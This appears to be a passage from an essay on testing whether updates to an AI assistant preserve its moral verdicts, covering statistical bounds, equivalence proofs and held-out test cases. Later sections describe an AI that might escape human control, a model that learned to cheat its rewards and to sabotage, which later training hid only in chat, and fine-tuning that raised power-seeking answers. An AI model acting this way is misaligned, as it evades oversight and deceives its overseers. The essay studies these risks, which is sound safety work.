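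Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Testing can establish even extreme reliability if a system rarely has to act and each test runs quickly. A program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need about 16 days of testing. An assistant with a million conversations a day acts far more often. But a company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought the cost of testing fault-tolerant systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. The company can therefore support a claim of one in a million if it has an inexpensive way to judge three million results.

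### Adding evidence from before the test

Before testing a system, engineers usually know something about how it was built and how similar ones have performed, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. But the method normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can honestly supply. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic full set of beliefs consistent with them.

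*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea. In its example, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands, the same rate as the company's margin. Before any testing, the expert must allow a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand, because the remaining 1% of doubt could be about a system that always fails. After only 50 clean tests, that chance falls to 0.057%, or about 1 in 1,750. If the company could be 99% sure that its update changes at most one verdict in 2,000, then 50 random conversations with unchanged verdicts would put the chance that the next verdict has changed below 1 in 1,000.

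The result in this example comes almost entirely from the initial 99%. Starting from 90%, the company would need about 80 clean cases to get below 1 in 1,000. That still seems remarkably few, so the argument depends on whether the company can justify the 90%. Its best evidence would be the record of past updates. If 20 updates that passed the anchor test all stayed within the margin on fresh cases, the zero-failure bound applies to the updates themselves, and up to 14% of such updates might still exceed the margin. That comes close to supporting 90%. Supporting 99% in the same way would take about 300 past updates.

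The method also has a floor, because Bishop and colleagues' expert can never claim a rate better than the original 1 in 2,000, however many clean tests follow. The floor disappears if the expert gives some probability to the system being perfect, as one might for a very simple program partly verified by proof. It is hard to see how anyone could believe this of a retrained language model, because training has adjusted the parameters behind every answer. Such a belief is also easily undermined. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some starting beliefs, no amount of clean testing after a single failure can restore the required confidence.

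### The old version as the answer key

Bishop and colleagues remark that a tester with unlimited representative cases and a perfect *oracle*, a method that always correctly determines whether a test succeeded, could measure a failure rate to any desired accuracy. They add that testers are never in this position. A developer checking whether a new version preserves the old one's verdicts comes unusually close, because logs of real conversations supply the cases and the old version's answers are the standard of comparison. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so a program can check by detecting where the two versions disagree.

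Three million cases are three days of conversations for the company. If no verdict changed, the rate of changed verdicts would be put below one in a million, which would be impractical to show if people had to judge every answer. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press whenever they did anything to an AI, to see a summary of how it behaves on every input that is safe and practical to test. Comparing the old and new versions of an AI on logged conversations is a limited form of this, and it is probably the strongest method available for supporting a claim about the rate.

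Run-to-run variation makes the comparison harder. At the lower of the two rates Kaplan cites, 2.8%, three million questions would produce about 84,000 differences even without an update. The company could measure how often the old version gives different verdicts on repeated runs, then check whether the old and new versions differ more often than that. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.8% to 2.9%, it would need about 340,000 comparisons of each kind, and hundreds of billions to detect one extra disagreement per million comparisons.

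The company would do better to ask both versions each of the 84,000 questions another 50 times. This would take 8.4 million more answers and show which verdicts have really changed. The procedure can still miss partial changes. If the old assistant always condemned an act and the new one condemns it 60% of the time, a single comparison reveals the difference only 40% of the time. To bound the rate of changes that large at one in a million, the company would need 7.5 million unchanged verdicts instead of three million.

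A logged conversation is also usable only until the new assistant answers differently from the old one. The user's next message responds to the old answer, so the rest of the log no longer fits, and someone has to simulate the user or stop there. The program that compares the answers will also make mistakes. If it misses one real change in ten, the company has to raise its bound by a ninth, and it can learn the program's error rate only by having people check a sample.

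When the old version is the standard, its errors count as correct. If both versions favor landlords over tenants, the comparison shows perfect agreement. The company also can't use the comparison to identify which undeclared changes are improvements.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much confidence in an old system can carry over to its replacement. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After ten clean tests of the new system, the lowest failure rate the assessor can safely claim is 0.5%. After 1,000, it is just over 0.1%, and it never gets better than that, because the assessor was never sure that the old system was any better. They also warn that using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as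 the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. So a company that has shown that two versions of an assistant agree can apply its opinion of the old version to the new one, but all its doubts about the old version apply too.

### Changes too serious to allow once

The tolerance premise requires the remaining changes to be mild as well as rare. Suppose the company has shown that fewer than 1 verdict in 1,000 has changed, and that 1 change in 100 could cause somebody to lose their home, savings or health. At a million conversations a day, there could be up to ten such cases daily. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once a year, the company would need to check about 1.1 billion random cases, or three years of conversations, and find none. Even that would not establish the severity claim, which is that no such cases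 occur.

Carlsmith describes an extreme version of this problem, called "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers of an advanced AI may have to rely on it to reject an option that would let it escape human control. They can't test this by offering it the real option, because a wrong choice would be a catastrophe and they couldn't learn from it and try again. They have to infer its behaviour on dangerous inputs from its behaviour on safe ones.

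Most of the company's serious cases are easier than that. Asking the assistant in a test whether a son may sell his confused mother's house harms nobody, however bad the answer. Carlsmith's problem arises when the assistant can act, for example by moving money between real accounts, and a realistic test would put real savings at risk. Even then, the inference isn't hopeless. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder if given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and notes that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. The AI also only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. But each time it moves to a new set of dangerous inputs, it must again succeed on the first attempt. An update may add another such attempt, since the updated system isn't the one that behaved well before.

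If testing can't establish that serious changes are absent, the company can try to make them matter less. There is a precedent at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its software protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system without software could provide more of the protection. Later statistical testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

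A second model that reviews the assistant's advice would be a backup of this kind, but the two failure rates can be multiplied only if the models fail independently. If the assistant gives seriously changed advice once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer independently misses one problem in 1,000, one case in a million reaches a user. If the reviewer instead misses half of the cases where the assistant fails, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000. Littlewood explains why separately written programs don't fail independently. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli add that no practicable experiment could confirm independence at the very low failure rates where engineers want to rely on it. A rule that a person must approve every transfer above a fixed sum would be a cruder backup, but it would be less likely to fail in the same cases as the assistant.

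### A hundred updates in a row

If each of 100 updates may change 0.3% of verdicts, together they can change as much as 30%, which happens when no two updates alter the same verdict. If the changes fall on verdicts at random and none is reversed, about 26% of verdicts will have changed (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). Later updates may undo some earlier changes, but the company can't count on that when every update shifts verdicts in the same direction, for instance towards pleasing users.

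Medical statisticians call gradual deterioration of this kind *bio-creep*. The name comes from drug trials that accept a new treatment if it isn't much worse than the current one, so a series of slightly worse drugs can each pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software that its makers keep revising. One simple policy compares each new version with the version in use, which encourages improvement but also lets losses build up. Another compares it with the version that regulators first approved. This sets a fixed standard, but a product that has improved a great deal can then lose all of its gains and still pass.

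For a company that wants preservation, the original version is clearly a better standard than the predecessor. Suppose the company draws 1,000 random conversations after the hundredth update, tests the first and latest versions on them, and finds no changed verdicts. The total change is then below 0.3%. A hundred comparisons between neighbouring versions, each with the same result, would guarantee only that it is below 30%. Comparisons with the predecessor are still useful because they show which update caused a change while it is still easy to reverse. Regulators do accept equivalence to an earlier product. Littlewood and colleagues mention the US rule that a new medical device may qualify for simpler approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and a hip implant reached patients through a chain of such equivalences.

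Each comparison with the original can still be wrong. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, a developer who proposes 100 bad ones should expect five to get through. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under policies that didn't control such errors. They designed two policies that spread the permitted error across the whole series of tests, and these limited the deterioration while still approving most of the useful changes. The simplest way to spread it is to divide the 5% equally. For 100 updates, each test may then pass a bad update only 0.05% of the time, and the company needs about 2,500 clean cases, instead of 1,000, to support a limit of 0.3%.

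Feng and colleagues also test only on data collected after a version has been proposed, so that nobody can tailor the version to the test. A company that replays the same 1,000 anchors 100 times has no such protection. Its staff will learn which anchors tend to fail and adjust the training until those anchors pass, even if nobody intends to cheat.

The original becomes a less useful standard as intended changes accumulate. After 100 updates, the company may have declared that hundreds of kinds of verdict should differ from the first version's, and most of the differences it finds will be ones it wanted. At some point it will have to adopt a newer version as the standard. It should do so deliberately, after reviewers have examined the total change so far, because every undeclared change they miss becomes part of the new standard.

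Users also change over the years. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods of controlling errors across a series of updates, including Feng and colleagues', assume that the data come from the same population throughout. If the company's customers were students at launch and are now mostly pensioners, it should compare the first and latest versions on the questions pensioners ask, including any that nobody asked the first version when it was new.

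## From tested cases to cases unlike them

The extension premise is that agreement on the tested cases carries over to untested cases within a stated margin, which the company set at 1 changed verdict in 2,000. For a random sample of real use, the zero-failure bound can provide such a margin. Anchors are not a random sample, so the company has to argue from the cases it tested to cases of other kinds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of this kind of argument, in which someone infers that an updated language model is safe because it meets or exceeds the safety benchmarks of two predecessors with over a year of safe use. It adds that confidence in such an inference depends on how well the tests cover the relevant conditions.

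### Rules that agree on every tested case

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem with reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Suppose every emerald that people examined before a certain date was green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are *grue* equally well. A thing is grue if it was examined before that date and is green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. The two hypotheses agree about every emerald examined before the date and disagree about all the others. Examining more emeralds before the date would not have helped to decide between them, because each would have been both green and grue.

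Reynolds points out that ordinary descriptions of a test can compete in the same way as contrived ones like "grue". A model that does well on a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions about a text it is given. Both descriptions fit the scores, and more questions of the same kind may never show which is right.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defines an AI system's response as "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system, every safe response in the training data is also saferous. The training examples alone therefore can't determine whether the system learned to give safe responses or saferous ones.

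The competing rules can also be quite natural. Suppose the company has four anchors about using other people's money.

| Anchor | Did the owner agree? | Is the owner worse off? | Settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A son empties his mother's account to pay his debts | No | Yes | Wrong |
| A carer keeps the change from a patient's shopping | No | Yes | Wrong |
| A daughter buys her father's groceries with his card, as he asked | Yes | No | Acceptable |
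| A nephew pays his aunt's heating bill from her account at her request | Yes | No | Acceptable |

Under a consent rule, using someone's money is wrong if the owner has not agreed. Under a loss rule, it is wrong if the owner ends up worse off. Both rules give all four settled verdicts, but they disagree on other cases. If a son secretly borrows £5,000 from his mother's savings and returns it with interest before she notices, he has done wrong under the consent rule but not under the loss rule. If his mother instead gladly gives him her savings and can then no longer pay her rent, taking the money is wrong under the loss rule but not under the consent rule. An update that replaced one rule with the other would leave every anchor in the table unchanged.

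The company could add the secret loan as an anchor if reviewers agree about it. That would separate these two rules, but it would not separate the consent rule from a rule that condemns using money only when the owner has not agreed and would object on finding out. If a son pays his mother's overdue bill from her account without asking, and she would have been glad, only the consent rule condemns what he did. Clear cases are especially bad at separating rules because the features that make an act wrong tend to occur together in them. Theft from a relative, for example, is a clear case partly because the victim neither agrees nor benefits.

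Ebtekar and colleagues count the rules that fit the results of a finite test. If there are n possible situations and k possible verdicts, and the test fixes the verdict in m situations, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe every situation, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. Even if all 1,000 anchors are different, 1,047,576 situations remain untested. With two possible verdicts, 2^1,047,576 rules fit every anchor, a number with more than 315,000 digits. In any untested situation, the act is wrong under exactly half of these rules. If all of them were equally likely, 1,000 unchanged anchors would provide no evidence about the next case.

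### What training favours

But training makes some of these rules much more probable than others, and an update starts from the old model, which already produces a verdict on every case.

This also limits what impossibility results can show. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests may be unable to single out one hypothesis about a system's alignment. It assumes that the system responds to clues about whether it is being evaluated, and that some available hypotheses agree on every test but differ elsewhere. The second assumption is reasonable for a large model, but it establishes only that these competing hypotheses are possible. The company needs to know how likely an update is to produce a system that fits one of them.

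Ebtekar and colleagues agree that learning is impossible without a bias towards some rules. Their example is an unknown function that turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, the function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three observations and turns 0 into 9. People prefer the first answer because it seems simpler, but simplicity depends on the language they use to describe the options. In a language that has "grue" as a basic word, a definition of "green" would have to mention a date. Goodman favoured words that people have already used in successful predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues favour rules that are *accessible*, meaning that a short program can produce them from the information already available. For a model that developers continue to train, this information can include the existing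 parameters.

If a learner favours short descriptions, an update is unlikely to make thousands of unrelated changes to the model's verdicts, because those changes would take a long description. Given the old model, the shortest description of the new verdicts is "the same as before". But "the same as before, except that lies are fine if they save money" is also short, so this bias offers little protection against a simple, systematic shift. That is the kind of change the company has most reason to fear after tax training.

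It is also uncertain how strongly real training has this bias. Ebtekar and colleagues' ideal learner would need unlimited computing power, and they describe the evidence that modern models resemble it as preliminary. They cite a proof that, in wide networks of a simple type, a disproportionately large share of parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random search of the settings would therefore tend to find the simpler functions, but it is an open question whether practical training does too.

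To rely on the bias, the company would have to know two quantities:

chance of a bad update ≤ s × a

A model is bad here if it exceeds the margin on untested cases. Among all the models that fit the training examples about equally well and keep every anchor, s is the largest share that could be bad, and a is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a bound of this form for dangerous models in an argument about a system that only makes predictions. If s were 1 in 10,000 and a were 20, the chance of a bad update would be at most 0.2%. If the tax examples happened to reward excuses for money-saving lies, a could be in the thousands, and the bound would be useless.

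The company doesn't know either number, but it can estimate the chance directly. It could repeat the update 50 times, with the training examples in a different random order each time, and count how many of the resulting models keep every anchor and still exceed the margin on fresh cases. This would be expensive, and the estimate would apply only to that update. Experiments on how changes spread through a model provide broader evidence about the same bias.

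The record of past updates is also evidence about the next one, although Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no number of past learning problems can logically determine the answer to the next. Past sunrises don't logically guarantee tomorrow's either, but they are still evidence for it. In relying on the record, the company assumes that the next update will resemble the earlier ones, and it should write down in what respects. If the last 20 updates all used the same base model and training method, a change to either should prompt the company to collect new evidence. Reynolds recommends stating the assumption that links observed cases to new ones, so that people can inspect and revise it.

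### Features that count differently in different cases

Suppose the updated assistant still treats deception as a point against an act in every anchor where it occurs. The company would like to conclude that it does so elsewhere. But the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued for *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature counting in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they had stolen it from a library. Similarly, deception usually counts against an act, but in a game of bluff it is part of the fun. Dancy concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of general principles, a position known as *particularism*.

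Generalists think moral judgment does depend on principles. Some reply that Dancy's description of the reason to return a borrowed book is incomplete, because the full reason is that one borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that never becomes irrelevant. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but deny that particularism follows, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. "Deception counts against an act unless everyone involved has agreed to a game that includes it" is a general principle, yet it allows deception to count against an act in one case and not in another.

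The extension premise concerns the difference between two versions of an assistant, so it doesn't depend on whether Dancy or the generalists are right about ethics. If Dancy is right, both versions could vary how they weigh deception from case to case and still agree with each other in every case. If the generalists are right, people's moral judgments may follow principles that the updated assistant does not. The company needs a limited form of generalism about the change itself, namely that any shift in how the assistant treats a feature depends on so few conditions that at least one tested case meets them all. McKeever and Ridge's reply doesn't establish this, because it allows a principle to have 30 conditions, and there may be no tested case that meets all of them.

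The way the company chose its cases determines how many conditions a change can depend on before the tests are likely to miss it. Suppose the 20 yes-or-no features occur independently, each in half of all situations. A change that depends on eight of them affects 1 situation in 256, and 1,000 random cases would include at least one of these 98% of the time. A change that depends on eleven affects only 1 in 2,048, which is within the margin. Random cases would therefore reveal most changes that matter. Anchors might reveal none of them, because a change may depend on a single condition that no anchor meets, such as reasonable people disagreeing about the case.

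If holism describes how a model judges, testing each feature in only one typical setting is a poor strategy. The company should test deception among friends and among strangers, with and without money at stake, and in cases where other considerations favour lying.

### Smoothness and covering sets

Learning theory offers guarantees about untested cases to anyone who can justify certain assumptions. One such assumption is *smoothness*, which means that similar situations receive similar treatment. Suppose ten features describe each situation on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how much money is at stake or how confused the mother is. Let g(x) be the amount by which the update changed the probability that the assistant condemns the act in situation x. If g can change by at most L for each unit of distance between situations, then in every situation

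|g(x)| ≤ η + Lr

Here η is the largest change found in any tested case, and r is the greatest distance from any situation to the nearest tested case. This guarantee would cover rare situations as well as common ones, so it could also support the severity claim.

A *covering set* is a set of test cases that leaves no situation further than r from a tested one. Building one is impractical because it takes too many tests. With a spacing of 0.1, it needs ten points along each feature, so ten features require 10¹⁰, or ten billion, points. At a million conversations a day, the company's users would take 27 years to have that many conversations. With twelve features, the number rises to a trillion. Even two points per feature would require 1,024 points for ten features, more than the company's 1,000 anchors.

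Moral verdicts also violate the assumption, because a single detail can be decisive. A son who sells his mother's house may be helping her or robbing her, depending on whether she agreed, and descriptions of the two cases may differ by only one word. Models can also be sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the rewordings in Libert and colleagues' experiments.

Because g measures the difference between two versions, a jump cancels out when both make it at the same point, but an update may move the jump. Suppose the old assistant refuses to rely on a mother's signature once her confusion exceeds 0.50 on the scale, and the new one refuses only above 0.53. Tests at 0.45 and 0.55 would show perfect agreement, even though the verdict has reversed for every mother between 0.50 and 0.53.

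### When the tests and the users differ

Another bound does not need smoothness and allows for a different mix of cases in testing and in use. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

The term d measures how much the two populations of cases differ. λ is the lowest sum of error rates in testing and in use that any single model of the relevant type could achieve. It is large if the correct answers follow one pattern in the tests and another in use, so that no such model could get both right. To measure λ, developers would need the correct answers for cases from actual use, which they usually don't have, so they normally have to assume that it is small.

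A preservation check largely avoids this problem because the old version's verdict counts as the correct one. Apart from run-to-run variation, the old version makes no errors by that standard in testing or in use, so λ is zero. λ matters again if the company asks whether the verdicts are right.

The difficulty then lies in d. Half of d is the largest difference between a set's share of test cases and its share of cases in use, among all sets on which two models of this type could disagree. Suppose lies that save money make up 3% of users' moral questions and appear in none of the anchors. If two models of this type could disagree about exactly those lies, ½d is at least 3%. Even if no verdict on an anchor changed, the bound would then allow 3% of verdicts in use to have changed, which is 60 times the margin.

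Large neural networks can disagree about almost any set of cases, so ½d will be below 1 in 2,000 only if the tests closely resemble actual use. And a company that has users' questions to test can count the disagreements directly. The bound is still useful as a warning. If a simple program can easily tell the anchors from real conversations, the company can't get its margin from the bound.

### Sampling requirements as well as cases

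Both bounds concern new cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) studies new *requirements*, which is closer to the extension premise. It builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard framework that relates the number of examples to how well a system will probably do on further examples from the same source. In the paper's extension, Aligned-PAC, a requirement consists of a way to score errors, a source of examples and an acceptable level of error. For the company, one requirement could be that no more than 1% of verdicts change on questions about a dependent relative's money. Evaluators draw requirements at random and then draw examples for each.

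Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a simple way to estimate how much worse a system does on fresh requirements than on those used in its training. They score each violation by squaring the amount by which the error exceeds the acceptable level. An error at or below that level scores zero, so doing unusually well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. To estimate the gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, evaluators need N fresh requirements with k examples each:

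N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

k = 1/ε

Both numbers are rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each. The same number of examples is needed from the training requirements, which brings the total to 70,120. Because of the squaring, even a gap of 0.1 could mean that a system met all its training requirements and missed every fresh one by about 32 percentage points. A more complex estimator reduces the total number of examples, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, halving the permitted error still requires about four times as many fresh requirements.

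They also describe a test that needs fewer examples, in which a system must pass every sampled requirement. With 2,100 examples, 35 for each of 60 requirements, a system has at most a 5% chance of passing if it violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 10 percentage points. This applies the logic of the zero-failure bound to requirements instead of cases. Lowering both thresholds from 10 to 1 would take 600 requirements with 3,466 examples each, or about 2.1 million examples.

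These guarantees assume that nobody adjusts the system after seeing the sampled requirements, which the company can ensure by keeping the requirements secret until training is over. They also assume that the requirements are independent draws from a population that represents what the company cares about. This is much harder to ensure, because there is no register of moral requirements to draw from. Staff could write thousands, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that many near-duplicates may leave important aspects of a task untested. They leave open how to construct the population. They suggest, among other things, having an AI agent propose requirements, but these could have the same blind spots as the system under test.

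The company could approximate such a population by asking several hundred carers, debt advisers, nurses and letting agents to submit requirements, then drawing 60 at random. A clean result would apply only to the kinds of requirement such people think of. But it would show the company how far agreement extends beyond the kinds of case its own staff thought to include, which no number of repeated anchors can show.

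### Proofs that two networks agree

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while a formal proof covers every input in a region. A proof that two versions of an assistant agree throughout a region would establish the extension premise there without assuming anything about sampling or smoothness.

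Researchers call this *equivalence verification*. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) discusses two standards for it. Under ε-equivalence, the two networks' numerical outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the region. Under Top-1 equivalence, both networks always rank the same answer first, which is closer to the idea of an unchanged verdict.

Their program, VeryDiff, starts with a region of inputs and works through both networks layer by layer. At each layer, it calculates one shape that must contain every value the old network could produce there, another for the new network, and a third for the difference between the two networks' values. When the networks are similar, the third shape can be much smaller than the one obtained by subtracting the first two. If the final difference is small enough, the program has proved ε-equivalence. Otherwise,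 it cuts the region in half and tries again on each part. Because the shapes are often larger than necessary, the program may fail to prove a true equivalence, but it never certifies a false one.

The general problem is hard even for simple networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as was already known for ε-equivalence. No known method solves every case of such problems efficiently as the networks grow. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function can be done efficiently when they have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete when they have two.

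A more basic obstacle is that the two networks usually disagree somewhere. Teuber and colleagues studied networks before and after pruning, which removes connections to make a network smaller. They observe that pruning invariably changes behaviour, so Top-1 equivalence typically can't be proved over a large region. They propose requiring agreement only where the old network's confidence in its answer reaches a chosen level. For an assistant, that would resemble an anchor test extended to every case in the region that the old version found clear, though it would still allow changes in less clear cases.

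The networks in this research are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. Teuber and colleagues' examples include networks that classify particle jets at CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to the related question of whether small changes to an input can alter a single network's confident answers. Earlier methods for that problem could handle 15 ReLUs. The new one handles networks 500 ReLUs wide, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs from sources such as wearable sensors. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a whole network with a *circuit*, a part of it that researchers think does a particular job, and proves that their outputs stay close for all inputs within a small distance of a given one.

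*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower kind of equivalence for language models. Its tool, Emerge, compares two programs that run the same model with the same parameters. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 further problems that developers confirmed. Some of its steps rely on randomised tests because the code involved is too opaque for proof. Emerge could help if the company moved its assistant to faster software, but it can't show that retraining preserved the assistant's verdicts, because retraining changes the parameters.

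Outside this research, people often claim equivalence on weaker grounds. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original. No claim had a numerical tolerance set in advance, and none came with the individual answers for the tasks it was based on. In the most extreme of the paper's own eight comparisons, the overall score differed by 0.58 percentage points, even though opposing changes totalled 17.66%.

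Even with much faster methods, the company would have to define the region. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that a proof of correctness needs a formal specification, which describes inputs as sets of vectors (lists of numbers). One of its examples requires a network to give the same answer to any two inputs that match on certain numbers. Suppose a network judged rental applications from a form on which one number recorded the applicant's race. Developers could specify that two applications differing only in that number must get the same answer, and try to prove that they do. In a conversation with an assistant, no single number records race, which may be apparent only from a surname or a remark about a neighbourhood.

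The most widely studied kind of region, a small ball around one sample, doesn't solve this problem. A language model converts words into vectors, and most points close to the vectors for "she agreed to the sale" don't correspond to any sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may lie far from them. To define a region such as "conversations in which a relative wants a confused person's money", the company would need a program that recognises these conversations, probably another neural network with errors of its own.

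The company could define an artificial region instead. A story template with 20 gaps and two phrases for each gap produces 1,048,576 texts. A computer can run both versions of the assistant on all of them, so no proof is necessary. The result would be complete for that template, but users describe their situations in their own words.

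## Whether a verdict under test shows the value at work in use

The measurement premise is that the verdict the assistant gives under test is the one that guides its conduct in use. Comparing two versions on every text from a story template still compares only their answers to test questions. A constant gap between answers and conduct would not undermine a claim of preservation. If both versions give the same answers and are slightly laxer in practice by the same amount, the assistant's conduct hasn't changed. But an update could change the conduct without changing the answers, and the comparison would not detect it.

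### Anchors as training targets

Training on the anchors can produce such an update. A company that wants to protect the assistant's judgments during tax training might mix in all 1,000 cases and reward the old verdicts. This may well help preserve those judgments, but a verdict that training was bound to produce is weak evidence about anything else.

Suppose that, without this precaution, an update that preserves the assistant's values leaves every anchor unchanged 90% of the time, and an update that damages them does so 30% of the time. A clean result then triples the odds that the values survived. If the company instead trains the assistant until it gives all 1,000 old verdicts, both chances rise to nearly 100%, and a clean result barely changes the odds.

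The same thing can happen even if nobody trains on the anchors. If the company keeps producing new versions until one passes, and each damaged version has an independent 30% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will. The anchors may also leak. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, note that models are trained on so much of the internet that they may recognise any public benchmark. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting", a term from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

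*Held-out anchors* restore part of the evidence. Before training, the company could draw 200 of its 1,000 anchors at random and hide them from everyone working on the update. If all 200 verdicts stay the same after the update, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of changed verdicts below 1.5% for cases like the anchors. The bound doesn't cover other kinds of cases, and the held-out anchors stop being good evidence once staff adjust the training in response to them.

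Kaplan took a similar precaution when measuring how harmful training data shifts a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points. That large fall was one reason for studying the topic further, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, and on those the share fell by 12 points. An effect normally shrinks somewhat on retesting when researchers picked the topic for its striking first result.

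As Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments and then misbehaved on six evaluations, including tests of sabotage. The researchers gave it further safety training on chat-style prompts, after which it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Holding out a random set of chat questions would probably not have revealed the problem, because the training had covered questions of that kind. To detect it, a developer has to hold out a whole type of task. The company could train on written cases and reserve tasks in which the assistant prepares tax returns or moves money in a simulated bank.

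### A shift that reasoning hides

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and businesses that deploy them can shorten or skip this step to save time and money. In October 2026, Kaplan showed that this setting can determine whether a test detects a shift.

Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions. One copy of each learned only from correct answers. For the others, Kaplan replaced some or all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so comparing the copies separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

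The main test had 30 non-medical questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined. Another 30 questions were about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were harmful requests it should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of one of the two tested models, classified the answers. On answers that took a clear position, its labels matched reviewers' 96% of the time.

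Before looking for shifts, Kaplan ran a *null test* to see how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Every version answered every question twice. On self-interest, each version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, about what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so more questions would improve precision far more than a better classifier would. The 30 self-interest questions could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 8 points with it off.

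The table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved, compared with the copy trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

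With reasoning on, the copy whose training was three-quarters harmful scored within 3 points of the correctly trained one. With reasoning off, the same copy gave aligned answers 30 points less often. On new medical questions, 2% of its answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity. On a scale for power-seeking, the 75% copy of Qwen had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful copy, and its answers on self-interest with reasoning off had moved the same proportion. These internal readings are hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it further, without making the model's behaviour on self-interest worse.

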